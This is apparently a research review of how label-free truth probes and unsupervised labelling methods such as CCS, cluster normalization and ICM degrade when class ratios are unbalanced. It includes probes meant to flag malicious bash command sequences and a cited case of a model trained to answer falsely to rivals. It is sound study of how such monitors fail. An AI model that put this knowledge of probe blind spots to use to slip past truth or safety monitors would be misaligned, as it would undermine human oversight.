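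Canavan and colleagues tried the method in a different setting and found no appreciable gain for either CCS or the principal-component probe. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked it to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct. The prompt also said that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

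The form of the distractor may explain the different result. "Banana" and "Shed" are the same two words throughout the dataset, so the prompts can easily form two clusters. The professor's answer is a different number in each problem, and it misleads the probe by agreeing with one of the solutions. Prompts that share this agreement may not have similar average activations, in which case the clusters would follow something else, such as the subject of the problem. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation and tried the method on only one of their datasets.

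### Every cluster has to be balanced

Cluster normalization also makes a stronger assumption about the base rate π than normalizing over the whole dataset does. When Laurito and colleagues average the difference between positive and negative completions, the truth terms cancel only if the two answers are correct equally often. If the average is taken within a cluster, this must be true in that cluster, and a balanced dataset can contain unbalanced clusters. Laurito and colleagues don't discuss this requirement, but it follows from their derivation.

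Suppose a dataset has two clusters of 50 questions each. The correct answer is "yes" for 45 questions in cluster A and 5 in cluster B, and "no" for the rest. The base rate of "yes" is therefore 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.5 in the whole dataset. The truth feature ay has a difference of 2 if the correct answer is "yes" and −2 if it is "no". The next table shows the effect of subtracting the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

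| Cluster | Correct answer | Questions | Truth difference, dataset-wide | Truth difference, within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes" | 45 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A | "No" | 5 | −2 | −3.6 |
| B | "Yes" | 5 | 2 | 3.6 |
| B | "No" | 45 | −2 | −0.4 |

Dataset-wide normalization subtracts zero, while cluster normalization subtracts 1.6 in cluster A and −1.6 in cluster B. The signs are still correct, but 90 of the 100 questions are now only 0.4 from the cut-off instead of 2. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the expected share of wrong verdicts rises from 2 to 31 per cent.

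Cluster normalization also makes the probe less likely to find the truth direction, because it reduces the variance of the truth difference from 4 to 1.44, or 36 per cent of its original value. Suppose a distractor divides each cluster evenly and has half the original variance of truth. Truth is more salient than the distractor after dataset-wide normalization, but less salient after cluster normalization, so the principal-component probe would then select the distractor.

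The loss is so large because the clusters predict the answers well. Answering "yes" for everything in cluster A and "no" for everything in cluster B would be right 90 per cent of the time, and subtracting each cluster's mean removes everything about truth that can be predicted from the cluster. If the base rates were 1 and 0, the subtraction would remove all the information about truth.

The misplaced cut-off would not show up in the published accuracies. Laurito and colleagues use cluster normalization only for training and normalize the test data across the whole dataset, because a probe should also work on new datasets that don't fit the training clusters. In the example, the test differences would again be 2 and −2, so a probe that had learned the truth direction would have the right cut-off. Test accuracy would fall only if training on the skewed clusters had produced a different direction.

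The experiments with random words and stated opinions didn't seriously test the assumption either. The distractors were random, so clusters based on them have about the same base rate as the whole dataset. Clusters based on subject or difficulty can be much more skewed. For example, a dataset's claims about simple arithmetic might be mostly true and its claims about medical myths mostly false.

Normalizing within small clusters removes some of the truth signal even if the questions in them are a random sample. Laurito and colleagues allow clusters of as few as five pairs, for which the most even split is three to two. If the dataset is balanced, about 6 per cent of random groups of five have the same correct answer throughout, and normalization then removes truth completely. On average, subtracting the mean removes 20 per cent of the variance of truth in groups of five and 2 per cent in groups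 of 50. Smaller clusters can isolate more distractors, but they also lose more of the truth signal.

The activations alone don't show whether a cluster has an excess of one correct answer. An unusual average difference between its positive and negative completions may come from that excess or from a distractor that all its questions share. Cluster normalization subtracts the whole difference in both cases.

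## What errors follow when the assumed ratio is wrong?

Normalizing a skewed cluster weakens the truth signal and moves the cut-off. Normalizing a whole dataset does the same if its base rate π is far from one half. Other balance constraints can force a classifier to mislabel examples, or reward it for detecting something other than truth. Simple cases show how large each error is.

### Forced mislabelling

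Suppose 90 of 100 questions have the answer "yes", but hard equipartition allows only 50 "yes" verdicts. At least 40 of the "yes" questions then get the verdict "no", so accuracy can't exceed 60 per cent. In general,

accuracy ≤ 1 − |π − 0.5|.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the inequality behind this ceiling, though its subject is fairness between groups of people rather than clustering. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the difference between the average verdict and the average correct answer can't be larger than the average absolute difference on individual questions, which is the error rate. These averages are the shares of "yes", so a classifier's error rate is at least the difference between its share of "yes" verdicts and the true share. Setting the classifier's share to one half gives the ceiling, whatever the features or training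 method.

| Base rate of "yes" | Best accuracy under equipartition (%) | "Yes" questions called "no", at best (%) | Accuracy of always answering "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 17 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 33 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 49 | 99 |

If more than three quarters of the answers are "yes", a collapsed classifier that always answers "yes" is more accurate than the best balanced one. But accuracy is misleading here, because it can hide complete failure on the smaller class. Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*, point out that the average error can be small even if a method loses a minority cluster entirely, so they also look at the highest error rate in any cluster. At π = 0.9, the highest error rate in either class is 100 per cent for the collapsed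 classifier and 44 per cent for the best balanced one.

With more than two classes, the minimum error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true class shares:

1 − Σₖ min(predicted share of class k, true share of class k).

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) derives the same quantity as the smallest share of labels that must change class for the predicted class shares to match the true ones. If one of ten classes contains half of the data and the other nine share the rest equally, requiring equal predicted shares limits accuracy to 60 per cent.

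Forcing small batches to split equally between the classes causes errors even if the whole dataset is balanced. Average accuracy can be at most 93 per cent for random batches of 32, the size used in the weak-to-strong experiments, and 86 per cent for batches of eight.

The errors are larger when batches differ in subject. Suppose the base rate is 0.9 in batches of arithmetic questions and 0.1 in batches about medical myths. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a classifier gives two groups the same share of positive verdicts, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, here 0.8. This holds for any common share, so changing the target from one half doesn't help. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of batch, the average error is at least 40 per cent even though the dataset as a whole is balanced.

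The ceiling applies to the labels that the constraint produces. A classifier trained on them can do better on new questions, where the constraint no longer applies. At any base rate above one half, the smallest possible share of "yes" questions that are mislabelled is below one half. If these were chosen at random, a classifier that couldn't distinguish them from the other "yes" questions would correctly label them all "yes", since that would be the more likely label. But equipartition mislabels the "yes" questions with the lowest scores. Low scores often result from features such as unusual wording, so the classifier can learn to repeat the error.

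### A reward for the wrong feature

A reward for marginal entropy can make an irrelevant feature score higher than truth, even though it doesn't force any particular class sizes. In *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering*, Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues (2013) use the example of two separate clusters of unequal size. Splitting the data at the gap between them gives a mutual information of H(π), where π is now one cluster's share of the data. Splitting the data into equal halves cuts through the larger cluster but gives 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. They conclude that maximising mutual information won't find clusters that are even slightly unbalanced.

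For yes/no questions with π = 0.9, the correct verdicts have a mutual information of 0.47 bits. If half of the questions are about history, a classifier that detects only whether a question is about history scores 1 bit. A consistency term doesn't help, because a paraphrase of a history question is still about history. Even a classifier that gives each question a probability of only 0.88 for one topic or the other, with the two topics equally common, matches the score of the correct verdicts.

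On balanced data, an irrelevant even split scores as well as the correct one but no better, as Bridle and colleagues had warned. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* with two bell-shaped clusters of equal size and a sharp boundary that halves the data in the wrong place.

Many earlier papers had nevertheless reported good clusters from maximising mutual information. Ver Steeg and colleagues attribute these results to the small size of the datasets. The methods estimate conditional entropy from a sample, and the estimate is high if a boundary runs between close neighbours. This penalises boundaries that cut through a dense cluster instead of the gap between clusters. With few data points, the penalty can outweigh the gain from equal class sizes, but it shrinks as the dataset grows because a smaller fraction of the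 points lies near enough to the boundary to matter.

Ver Steeg and colleagues simulated two clusters, one twice as large as the other. An even split of the data has only 0.08 bits more marginal entropy than the natural split between the clusters. The natural split had the higher estimated mutual information on small samples, but the even split did on large ones, so collecting more data made the result worse. Researchers had not noticed this flaw in earlier tests, which used small, nearly balanced datasets.

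This explanation covers methods that rely on such estimates. A consistency term that distorts each input by a fixed amount has a more lasting effect, because the fraction of points within a fixed distance of the boundary doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. But it favors the natural split over an irrelevant one only if the irrelevant boundary passes through a dense region. If history questions form their own cluster, the term penalizes the boundary around them as little as it penalizes the natural one.

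*Information-Maximization Clustering based on Squared-Loss Mutual Information* (2011) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. It compares two versions of a clustering method, one that assumes equal classes and one that uses the true proportions. The two performed almost the same over 100 runs on three artificial two-class datasets in which the smaller class made up between 20 and 50 per cent of the data. The same was true on a four-class dataset. The paper concludes that one may assume equal proportions when the true ones are unknown.

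The choice of objective may explain the difference. Squared-loss mutual information replaces the logarithm with a square:

S = ½ [(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ² / p̄ₖ − 1].

If every prediction is 0 or 1, an input in class k contributes 1/p̄ₖ to the sum. A fraction p̄ₖ of the inputs belongs to that class, so each non-empty class contributes 1 in total, whatever its size. With two non-empty classes, S is ½ for both a 90–10 split and a 50–50 split. Unlike ordinary mutual information, S doesn't favour even splits over uneven ones when predictions are confident, so the 2011 result probably doesn't carry over to objectives that maximise marginal entropy. The comparison also shows only that the two versions agreed, and both could have become less accurate as the classes became less equal.

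### Less variance for truth

Truth probes that centre the activations lose part of the signal itself. Suppose a completion has a truth component of +a if it is true and −a if it is false. The difference between the positive and negative completions is then 2a for a "yes" question and −2a for a "no" question, and its mean over the dataset is 2a(2π − 1). Centring subtracts this mean, which leaves

4a(1 − π) for "yes" questions and −4aπ for "no" questions.

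The two groups are a distance 4a apart, so by the formula d²π(1 − π) from the discussion of variance penalties, the variance of these differences is

16a²π(1 − π).

*Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the same formula for any mixture of two classes. If the distance between the class means is large compared with the spread within each class, the first principal component points from one class mean to the other, and the sign of a data point's score identifies its class. The result applies to mixtures in which nothing else varies as much as the classes do. Activations also contain other features, and a probe can fit one of those instead.

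Dong and colleagues explain the factor π(1 − π) intuitively. Variance is half the average squared difference between two randomly chosen data points. If both points belong to the same class, their difference is only noise and does not depend on the distance between the classes. When the classes are equal in size, half of all pairs contain one point from each class. That share falls to 18 per cent at π = 0.9 and 2 per cent at π = 0.99.

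Suppose the activations also contain a distractor that divides the questions evenly and takes the values +b and −b in the two completions. Its difference is 2b or −2b, with a variance of 4b², and centring doesn't reduce it. The distractor has more variance than truth if

b > 2a√(π(1 − π)).

| Base rate | Variance of the truth difference | Distractor amplitude with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
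| 0.5 | 4a² | a |
| 0.6 | 3.84a² | 0.98a |
| 0.75 | 3a² | 0.87a |
| 0.9 | 1.44a² | 0.6a |
| 0.99 | 0.16a² | 0.2a |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A base rate of 0.6 barely affects the principal-component probe. At 0.9, the probe tracks any balanced distractor with an amplitude above 0.6a, where a is the amplitude of truth in the original activations, even if truth is up to two thirds stronger than the distractor.

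CCS can be more sensitive still. Laurito and colleagues argue that it also favours high-variance features. Variance squares the distance from the cut-off, so a few distant "no" questions raise it considerably, but CCS's confidence loss levels off once a prediction is confident and depends mostly on the "yes" questions, which lie close to the cut-off. At π = 0.9 without noise, and with weights of the same length for both probes, the distractor has the lower loss at an amplitude between 0.2a and 0.36a, depending on that length. With unlimited weights and no noise, both probes can reduce their loss to zero.

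At π = 1, centring removes the truth component completely. The formula is symmetric, so it predicts the same at π = 0. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free probes did much worse when all the training claims were correct, as predicted, but not when all of them were incorrect. The algebra assumes that true and false statements have equal and opposite components in every question, but real activations need not have this structure.

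Published guarantees for clustering also weaken as classes become unequal. For PCA followed by K-means, Dong and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the method is as accurate as possible if the distance between cluster centres, measured in units of noise, is at least of order 1/√β. Here β is the size of the smallest cluster divided by the average cluster size. It is 1 for equal clusters, 0.2 for a 90–10 split and 0.02 for a 99–1 split, so the required distance is about 2.2 times as large for a 90–10 split as for equal clusters, and about 7 times as large for a 99–1 split. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a method may work even when they aren't met. The proofs also don't cover methods that enforce balance, which are subject to the accuracy ceiling at any distance.

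Unequal classes can even be an advantage for a method that looks for something other than variance. Eppert, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Recovering Imbalanced Clusters via Gradient-Based Projection Pursuit*, study data that have the same variance in every direction, so that PCA can't find anything. One hidden direction contains two clusters, and all the others contain only Gaussian noise. After centring and scaling, the clusters lie at

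√((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the smaller cluster's share. For p = 0.1 the positions are 3 and −1/3.

Eppert and colleagues' method searches for the direction with the highest average of max(0, x)², where x is a data point's score along that direction. If the smaller cluster contains a fraction p of the data, this average is p × (1 − p)/p = 1 − p in the hidden direction, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian noise. A cluster with 10 per cent of the data therefore gives 0.9, while two equal clusters give 0.5 and can't be distinguished from noise by this measure. Eppert and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, a number of samples proportional to d²p² is enough to find the direction, where d is the number of dimensions and p is between 1/√d and one half. Reducing the smaller cluster from 40 to 10 per cent of the data reduces this number by a factor of sixteen. Using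 the method for a truth probe would mean assuming that truth is the most unevenly split feature, instead of assuming that it divides the questions evenly. The method could then pick out a rare but irrelevant feature, such as a formatting error in a few prompts.

### A misplaced cut-off

Even a probe that finds the truth direction can give wrong answers. At π = 0.9, centring leaves differences of 0.4a and −3.6a, as in the skewed cluster described earlier. If each difference also contains noise with a standard deviation of a, accuracy falls from 97.7 to 69 per cent. The probe answers almost all "no" questions correctly but only 66 per cent of "yes" questions. It answers "no" to 41 of every 100 questions, and only ten of those answers are correct.

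The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and compares it with a median cut-off.

| Base rate | Accuracy with centring (%) | Highest possible accuracy with a median cut-off (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 96.4 | 90 | 0.998 |
| 0.75 | 88.1 | 75 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 69.0 | 60 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 52.1 | 51 | 0.998 |

Centring lowers accuracy less than a median cut-off at every skewed base rate in the table, because it can assign different numbers of examples to the two classes. The loss depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2a instead of a, accuracy at π = 0.9 is still about 98 per cent.

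Without noise, the cut-off in this model is always correct. The centred difference for a "yes" question, 4a(1 − π), is positive for any π below 1. This assumes that truth is equally strong in every question. If its strength varies, centring can reverse a verdict even without noise.

For example, suppose one question has the answer "yes" and two have the answer "no", and their differences along the truth direction are 1, −4 and −1. All three signs are correct before centring, but subtracting the mean of −1.33 gives 2.33, −2.67 and 0.33. The last question is now classified as "yes", and accuracy falls to two thirds. The difference of −4 lowers the mean so much that the other "no" question ends up above it. An unequal ratio makes such reversals more likely because it moves the mean towards the more common answer. The two models agree at π = 1, where the average truth difference disappears and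 the remaining differences no longer indicate the correct answer.

### When the ranking survives

Centring, like Sinkhorn balancing with two classes, leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the AUROC in the table is the same at every base rate. The probe still has nearly all its information about truth. A better cut-off would restore the accuracy, but choosing one requires some labelled examples or an estimate of the base rate.

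This only works if all the scores move by the same amount. If each batch or cluster has its own mean subtracted, questions from different batches move by different amounts. Suppose the two kinds of batch have base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, again with noise of standard deviation a. Most "yes" questions come from the first kind and now have a difference of 0.4a, while most "no" questions come from the second and have a difference of −0.4a. The typical gap between "yes" and "no" questions shrinks from 4a to 0.8a. The AUROC is still 0.998 within each batch, but it falls to 0.77 over the whole dataset.

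The ranking also fails if the probe has learned the wrong direction. In the example with a balanced distractor at π = 0.9, the principal component of a very large dataset is the truth direction if the distractor's amplitude is slightly below 0.6a, and the AUROC is 0.998. Slightly above 0.6a, the principal component is the distractor's direction. If the distractor is unrelated to truth, the AUROC is then 0.5, and no cut-off can repair the probe because its scores contain no information about the answers. In a smaller dataset the two variances are only estimates, and the probe may learn a mixture of both directions when the amplitude is near 0.6a.

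Low accuracy alone doesn't show which error has occurred. Measuring the AUROC, which requires labels, distinguishes them, because a high value means that only the cut-off is wrong. But a high AUROC isn't always enough for practical use, because it ignores the base rate. Suppose only one question in a hundred has the answer "yes", and the cut-off is halfway between the two groups. With the same noise, the probe has an AUROC of 0.998 and detects 98 per cent of the "yes" questions, but it also answers "yes" to 2.3 per cent of the "no" questions. Because "no" questions are far more numerous, only 30 per cent of its "yes" answers are correct.

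### Hard constraints, soft penalties and hinges

The size of these errors depends on how strictly a method enforces balance. Assran and colleagues compare SwAV's equal class totals and VICReg's variance penalty with Masked Siamese Networks, whose loss is the disagreement between two views of an image minus a weighted marginal entropy.

The table compares the three kinds of constraint for yes/no questions at π = 0.9. It assumes a fully confident classifier, except in the third row, which assumes a linear probe whose weight vector has a limited length.

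| Error | Hard equipartition | Reward for marginal entropy | Variance hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mislabelling | At least 40% of questions | 0 to 40%, depending on the weight | None with a target of 0.3, at least 10% with a target of 0.4 |
| Wrong feature | Excludes the correct split | Favours an irrelevant even split by 0.53 bits times the weight | No preference with a target of 0.3 |
| Weaker truth signal | Doesn't alter the activations | Doesn't alter the activations | Truth needs weights 1.7 times as long as on balanced data |
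| Misplaced cut-off | At the median | Between the correct place and the median | Anywhere in the accepted range |

A hard constraint helps if its ratio is right. *Sinkhorn Label Allocation* (2021), which sets upper limits on class shares when training on partly labelled images, reports an error of 5.2 per cent with these limits and 9.7 per cent without them, given 40 labelled photographs and correctly specified proportions. If the ratio is wrong, a hard constraint still enforces it, regardless of the data. If the true classes are unequal, equipartition has to place its boundary either through the larger class or along an irrelevant feature that divides the data evenly. Splitting the larger class separates similar questions, which makes consistent and confident answers harder, so training may settle on the irrelevant feature.

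With a soft penalty, other evidence can outweigh the assumed ratio. Suppose that calling a "yes" question "no" adds c to the other loss terms for that question, and that the marginal entropy has weight γ. If c is the same for every question, it pays to relabel questions until the share q of "yes" verdicts satisfies

log₂(q / (1 − q)) = c/γ.

At π = 0.9, the penalty causes no relabelling if c exceeds 3.2γ. If c is twice γ, the share falls to 0.8 and 10 per cent of all verdicts are wrong. If c equals γ, the share falls to two thirds and 23 per cent are wrong. The penalty therefore causes errors mainly on questions where the other terms provide little evidence, which may be the difficult questions where the classifier is most needed.

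Chiaroni, Dolz and colleagues (2022), in *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery*, try to reduce the bias towards equal classes by adjusting the balance between marginal and conditional entropy. They multiply the conditional entropy by a number between 0 and 1, which they select using labelled images. Changing this number doesn't affect the choice between two fully confident splits, because both have a conditional entropy of zero. An irrelevant even split therefore still has an advantage over a correct uneven one, because its marginal entropy is higher. Their method can avoid the irrelevant split because it also trains on the labelled images, many of which that split would misclassify.

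A hinge with a sufficiently low target is flat between the correct split and an even one, so it doesn't favour an irrelevant feature over truth, but it doesn't favour truth either. Its limits on the share of "yes" verdicts hold only if it measures verdicts between 0 and 1. A linear probe's raw score has no upper limit, so the probe can reach any target by increasing its weights. To reach the same standard deviation along the truth direction as on balanced data, the weights must be 1.7 times as large at π = 0.9 and five times as large at π = 0.99. If another part of the training penalises large weights, it again favours a balanced distractor. A hinge on the raw score also leaves the cut-off undetermined, because variance doesn't depend on the mean. Centring the activations would set the cut-off, but it brings back the assumption that the average difference between "yes" and "no" completions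 is zero.

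## How do truth probes and language-model labelling perform on unbalanced data?

The formulas for centring predict that label-free truth probes get worse as the base rate moves away from one half. Experiments usually confirm this, but there is an exception. Methods that ask the language model for labels instead of using a probe have no explicit rule about class sizes, but most of their published results come from roughly balanced data.

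### Skewed versions of the original datasets

Angsten and Hays set out to replicate the results of Burns and colleagues and noticed that all the datasets were balanced. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), they used some of the original models and datasets, but removed questions with one of the two answers from the datasets to get the ratio they wanted.

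On IMDB, where CCS judges whether a film review is positive, accuracy and AUROC both fell as the class ratio became more uneven, with the drop becoming considerable at 20/80. On RTE, where CCS judges whether one sentence follows from another, the drop was smaller and became considerable only at 10/90. Angsten and Hays were surprised by how robust CCS was on some datasets.

The drop in AUROC suggests that CCS had probably found a worse direction as well as a wrong cut-off, as one would expect if truth becomes less salient on unbalanced data. By the variance formula, the variance of truth at a 20/80 split is only 64 per cent of its value at 50/50.

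Removing questions also shrinks the training set, which could account for part of the drop. If a balanced set has 300 questions of each kind, a 10/90 ratio leaves 333 of the 600, with only 33 of the rarer kind. The smaller drop on RTE does not necessarily mean that CCS handled imbalance better there. Its accuracy on RTE may have been near chance to begin with, leaving little to lose. Schouten and Bloem found CCS close to chance on RTE with Llama-2-7b, but Angsten and Hays used other models, so this may not apply to their results.

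### Maths solutions from all wrong to all right

Canavan and colleagues knew of no earlier label-free work with language models on unbalanced data. They used GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained language model, was given a problem and one solution in each prompt and judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 per cent, and the label-free methods couldn't use this share. They measured AUROC on separate data.

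| Method | How it scores a solution | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers | None |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | The same, after worked examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | The same, after worked examples that the model labelled itself | None |
| CCS, principal component | Position along a direction fitted to the training set | None |
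| Ensemble of 128 or 256 probes | Weighted sum of the probes' scores | None, or those of an easy task |
| Easy-task probe | Position along a direction fitted to comparisons of numbers | Those of the easy task |
| CCS combined with the easy task | Position along a direction fitted to both datasets | Those of the easy task |
| Upper bounds | Few-shot prompt or probe with correct labels | Those of the training set |

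When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and the principal-component probe did significantly worse than with a balanced training set, as predicted. When all the solutions were incorrect, both probes did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising but do not explain it.

A possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more in how false they appear. Suppose three incorrect solutions have truth differences of −6, −2 and −1. Subtracting their mean of −3 leaves −3, 1 and 2, which still have a variance of 4.7 along the truth direction, so a probe can find that direction from incorrect solutions alone. If three correct solutions have differences of 3.5, 3 and 2.5, subtracting the mean leaves a variance of only 0.17. The test data contain both kinds of solution, and a probe that has found the truth direction ranks them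 well regardless of the mean subtracted during training.

This is plausible given how the solutions were labelled. They come from Wen and colleagues, who checked both the final answer and the intermediate steps. A solution can therefore count as incorrect because of one faulty step or because it is wrong from the start, so incorrect solutions may vary more than correct ones, which must pass both checks. CCS would benefit from this extra variation because its confidence loss favours directions with high variance.

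Llama 3.1 8B may also mistake many incorrect solutions for correct ones. If its activations represent 30 per cent of the incorrect solutions as true, a probe trained only on incorrect solutions still receives a mix of activations representing true and false. Both explanations are conjectures. One could test them by training a probe with labels and comparing how widely its scores vary among correct solutions and among incorrect ones.

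### Safe and malicious commands

Canavan and colleagues also tested safe and malicious sequences of ten bash commands. The 3,438 sequences came from 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for every malicious one, and no task appeared in both the training and test data. The training set was 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe. Even if the 99 per cent set used every safe training sequence, it would contain fewer than 20 malicious ones.

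With the two skewed training sets, only the easy-task probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. This probe learns only from comparisons of numbers, so the ratio of safe to malicious sequences can't affect it. But with the 8B model it reached only 0.67, while CCS trained on the balanced set reached 0.75. Labels from an easy task can replace an assumption about class proportions only if the probe generalizes to the harder task, and here that depended on the model.

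Scores were already low with the balanced training set. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2026 summary of the work by the same researchers, attributes this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that relied on length would rank them little better than chance.

Another difference between the classes makes the scores hard to interpret. Canavan and colleagues note that 58 per cent of the safe sequences contain at least one step written by a weaker language model, while none of the malicious ones do. A probe that detected only such steps would rank the safe sequence higher in 58 per cent of comparisons and tie in the rest, for an AUROC of 0.79. This is higher than any label-free result with the skewed training sets. The feature also divides the safe sequences almost evenly, so it could be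 salient even in a training set without malicious sequences. The reported scores can't show whether any probe used this feature.

### The sign and the cut-off

Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues use labels to choose the sign of CCS and the principal-component probe, keeping the sign that gives the higher AUROC. They do the same for probes trained with labels when all the training examples belong to one class. An AUROC of 0.25 therefore counts as 0.75, and none of these probes can score below 0.5.

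*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example of how this choice can hide a probe's failure. It studies a language model whose prescribed answer is true when it deals with an ally and false when it deals with a rival. A probe trained with truth labels on the ally cases ranked the rival cases almost perfectly in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.006. Choosing the sign afterwards would have raised the score to 0.994 and made the probe seem to detect truth, although it tracked the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of cases reached 1.000 without any reversal.

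Canavan and colleagues evaluate the skewed training sets only by how well the scores rank sequences, so a misplaced cut-off would not show up in their results. Even a well-chosen cut-off would produce many false alarms. Suppose one sequence in a hundred is malicious and the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 90 per cent of the malicious sequences would also flag 63 per cent of the safe ones at an AUROC of 0.75, and 38 per cent at an AUROC of 0.87. At the higher AUROC, that is about 42 safe sequences flagged for every malicious one caught.

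### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label search of Wen and colleagues, looks for a set of labels D with a high value of

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability that a language model gives to the label yᵢ of statement xᵢ when its prompt contains all the other labelled statements, and I(D) counts contradictions. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and repeats four steps:

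1. Pick a statement, preferably one with a logical connection to statements that already have labels.
2. Give it the label that the language model finds most probable.
3. If two labels contradict each other, replace them with the consistent combination that has the highest U.
4. Keep the new labels if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and decreases during the search.

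Unlike marginal entropy, the first part of the objective favours uneven classes in general, not just labels that are all the same. The table shows this using a predictor that ignores the statements and estimates each of 100 labels from the other 99, adding one to the count of each class so that no probability is zero. It lists the sum of the predictor's log-probabilities.

| "False" labels among 100 | Sum of log-probabilities (bits) | Marginal entropy (bits) |
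|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −9.5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | −48.3 | 0.47 |
| 50 | −101.4 | 1 |

A language model also uses the statements to predict labels, which makes correct labels easier to predict than arbitrary ones. This gain has to exceed the loss in predictability from using both labels. If the other 99 labels are all "true", the predictor in the example gives odds of 100 to 1 for another "true", and the statement would have to provide stronger evidence than that to be labelled "false". On skewed data, ICM may therefore make the opposite error to equipartition and assign doubtful members of the rarer class to the larger one. Wen and colleagues did not test this.

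The penalty for contradictions is weak on its own. Each contradictory pair is counted twice, so it adds 2 to the sum I(D). Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and at that value a gain of just over 0.04 in the summed log-probability (in natural logarithms) outweighs the penalty for one pair. They found that maximising U still left many contradictions, so the search repairs them separately in the third step.

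The consistency rules matter more on some tasks than others. Removing them made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the search still rarely gave every statement the same label. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, the search almost always gave every statement the same label without the rules.

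On Alpaca, the consistency rule can work as a balance constraint. "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A", and in a similar example Wen and colleagues require the two statements to have opposite labels. If a dataset contains every comparison in both orders, exactly half of the labels must then be "true". Half is also the correct share whichever responses are better, just as it is for contrast pairs. The rule for GSM8K sets no minimum share of "true" labels.

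On TruthfulQA, the rule reveals information about the correct labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that it requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels match, and different labels if they don't. Giving every answer the same label therefore breaks the rule whenever a question has both true and false answers, and one obvious answer can determine the labels of all the other answers to that question.

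The next table shows percentage accuracy after training on labels from ICM or from people, and for CCS with the best layer and sign.

| Task | ICM | Given labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human judgement each) | 53.0 |

Wen and colleagues report training sets of 2,048 to 2,560 examples but don't give the share of true statements. Shrivastava and colleagues, who used the same datasets, describe their own training sets as approximately balanced and call this an idealized condition. ICM's accuracy was nearly equal to that of training on correct labels, but this may not hold with a different share of true statements.

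Theory doesn't settle this either. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) relate ICM to a search for the labels with the shortest description, where labels have short descriptions if a pretrained model assigns them a high joint probability. They prove a lower bound on accuracy for a version that also uses some correct labels, but it is partly a conjecture that a search without any labels can achieve the same. Giving every example the same label can have a very short description, so something else has to rule it out, such as labelled examples, logical rules or the model's prior for the task.

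Shrivastava and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing ICM, even with the original code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the labels had collapsed to a single class, because on balanced data, random labels and the same label for every example would both be right about half of the time.

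### Bootstrapped few-shot labelling

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested bootstrapped few-shot labelling, which needs less compute than ICM, on the same datasets. The language model first labels statements without worked examples. Eight of these labelled statements become the worked examples in a new prompt, and the model labels the data again. The final prompt contains 128 examples with the new labels. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of statements, rather than with its square as in ICM, because the method doesn't calculate how well the labels predict one another.

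Correct labels on the worked examples matter more on some tasks than on others. On Alpaca, one example with a random label was almost as useful as several with correct labels. On GSM8K, prompts with random labels levelled off at about 61 per cent accuracy, compared with up to 68 per cent for correct labels, and bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to bring much improvement.

A skewed dataset also produces skewed prompts. If 99 per cent of sequences are safe and the model labels every sequence correctly, 92 per cent of random prompts with eight examples and 28 per cent of those with 128 examples contain no malicious sequence. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, found that uneven classes in the pool of worked examples significantly reduce performance even when people have labelled the pool, and that traditional rebalancing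 methods don't solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping, among other methods, on the skewed command sequences, and its AUROC didn't exceed 0.75.

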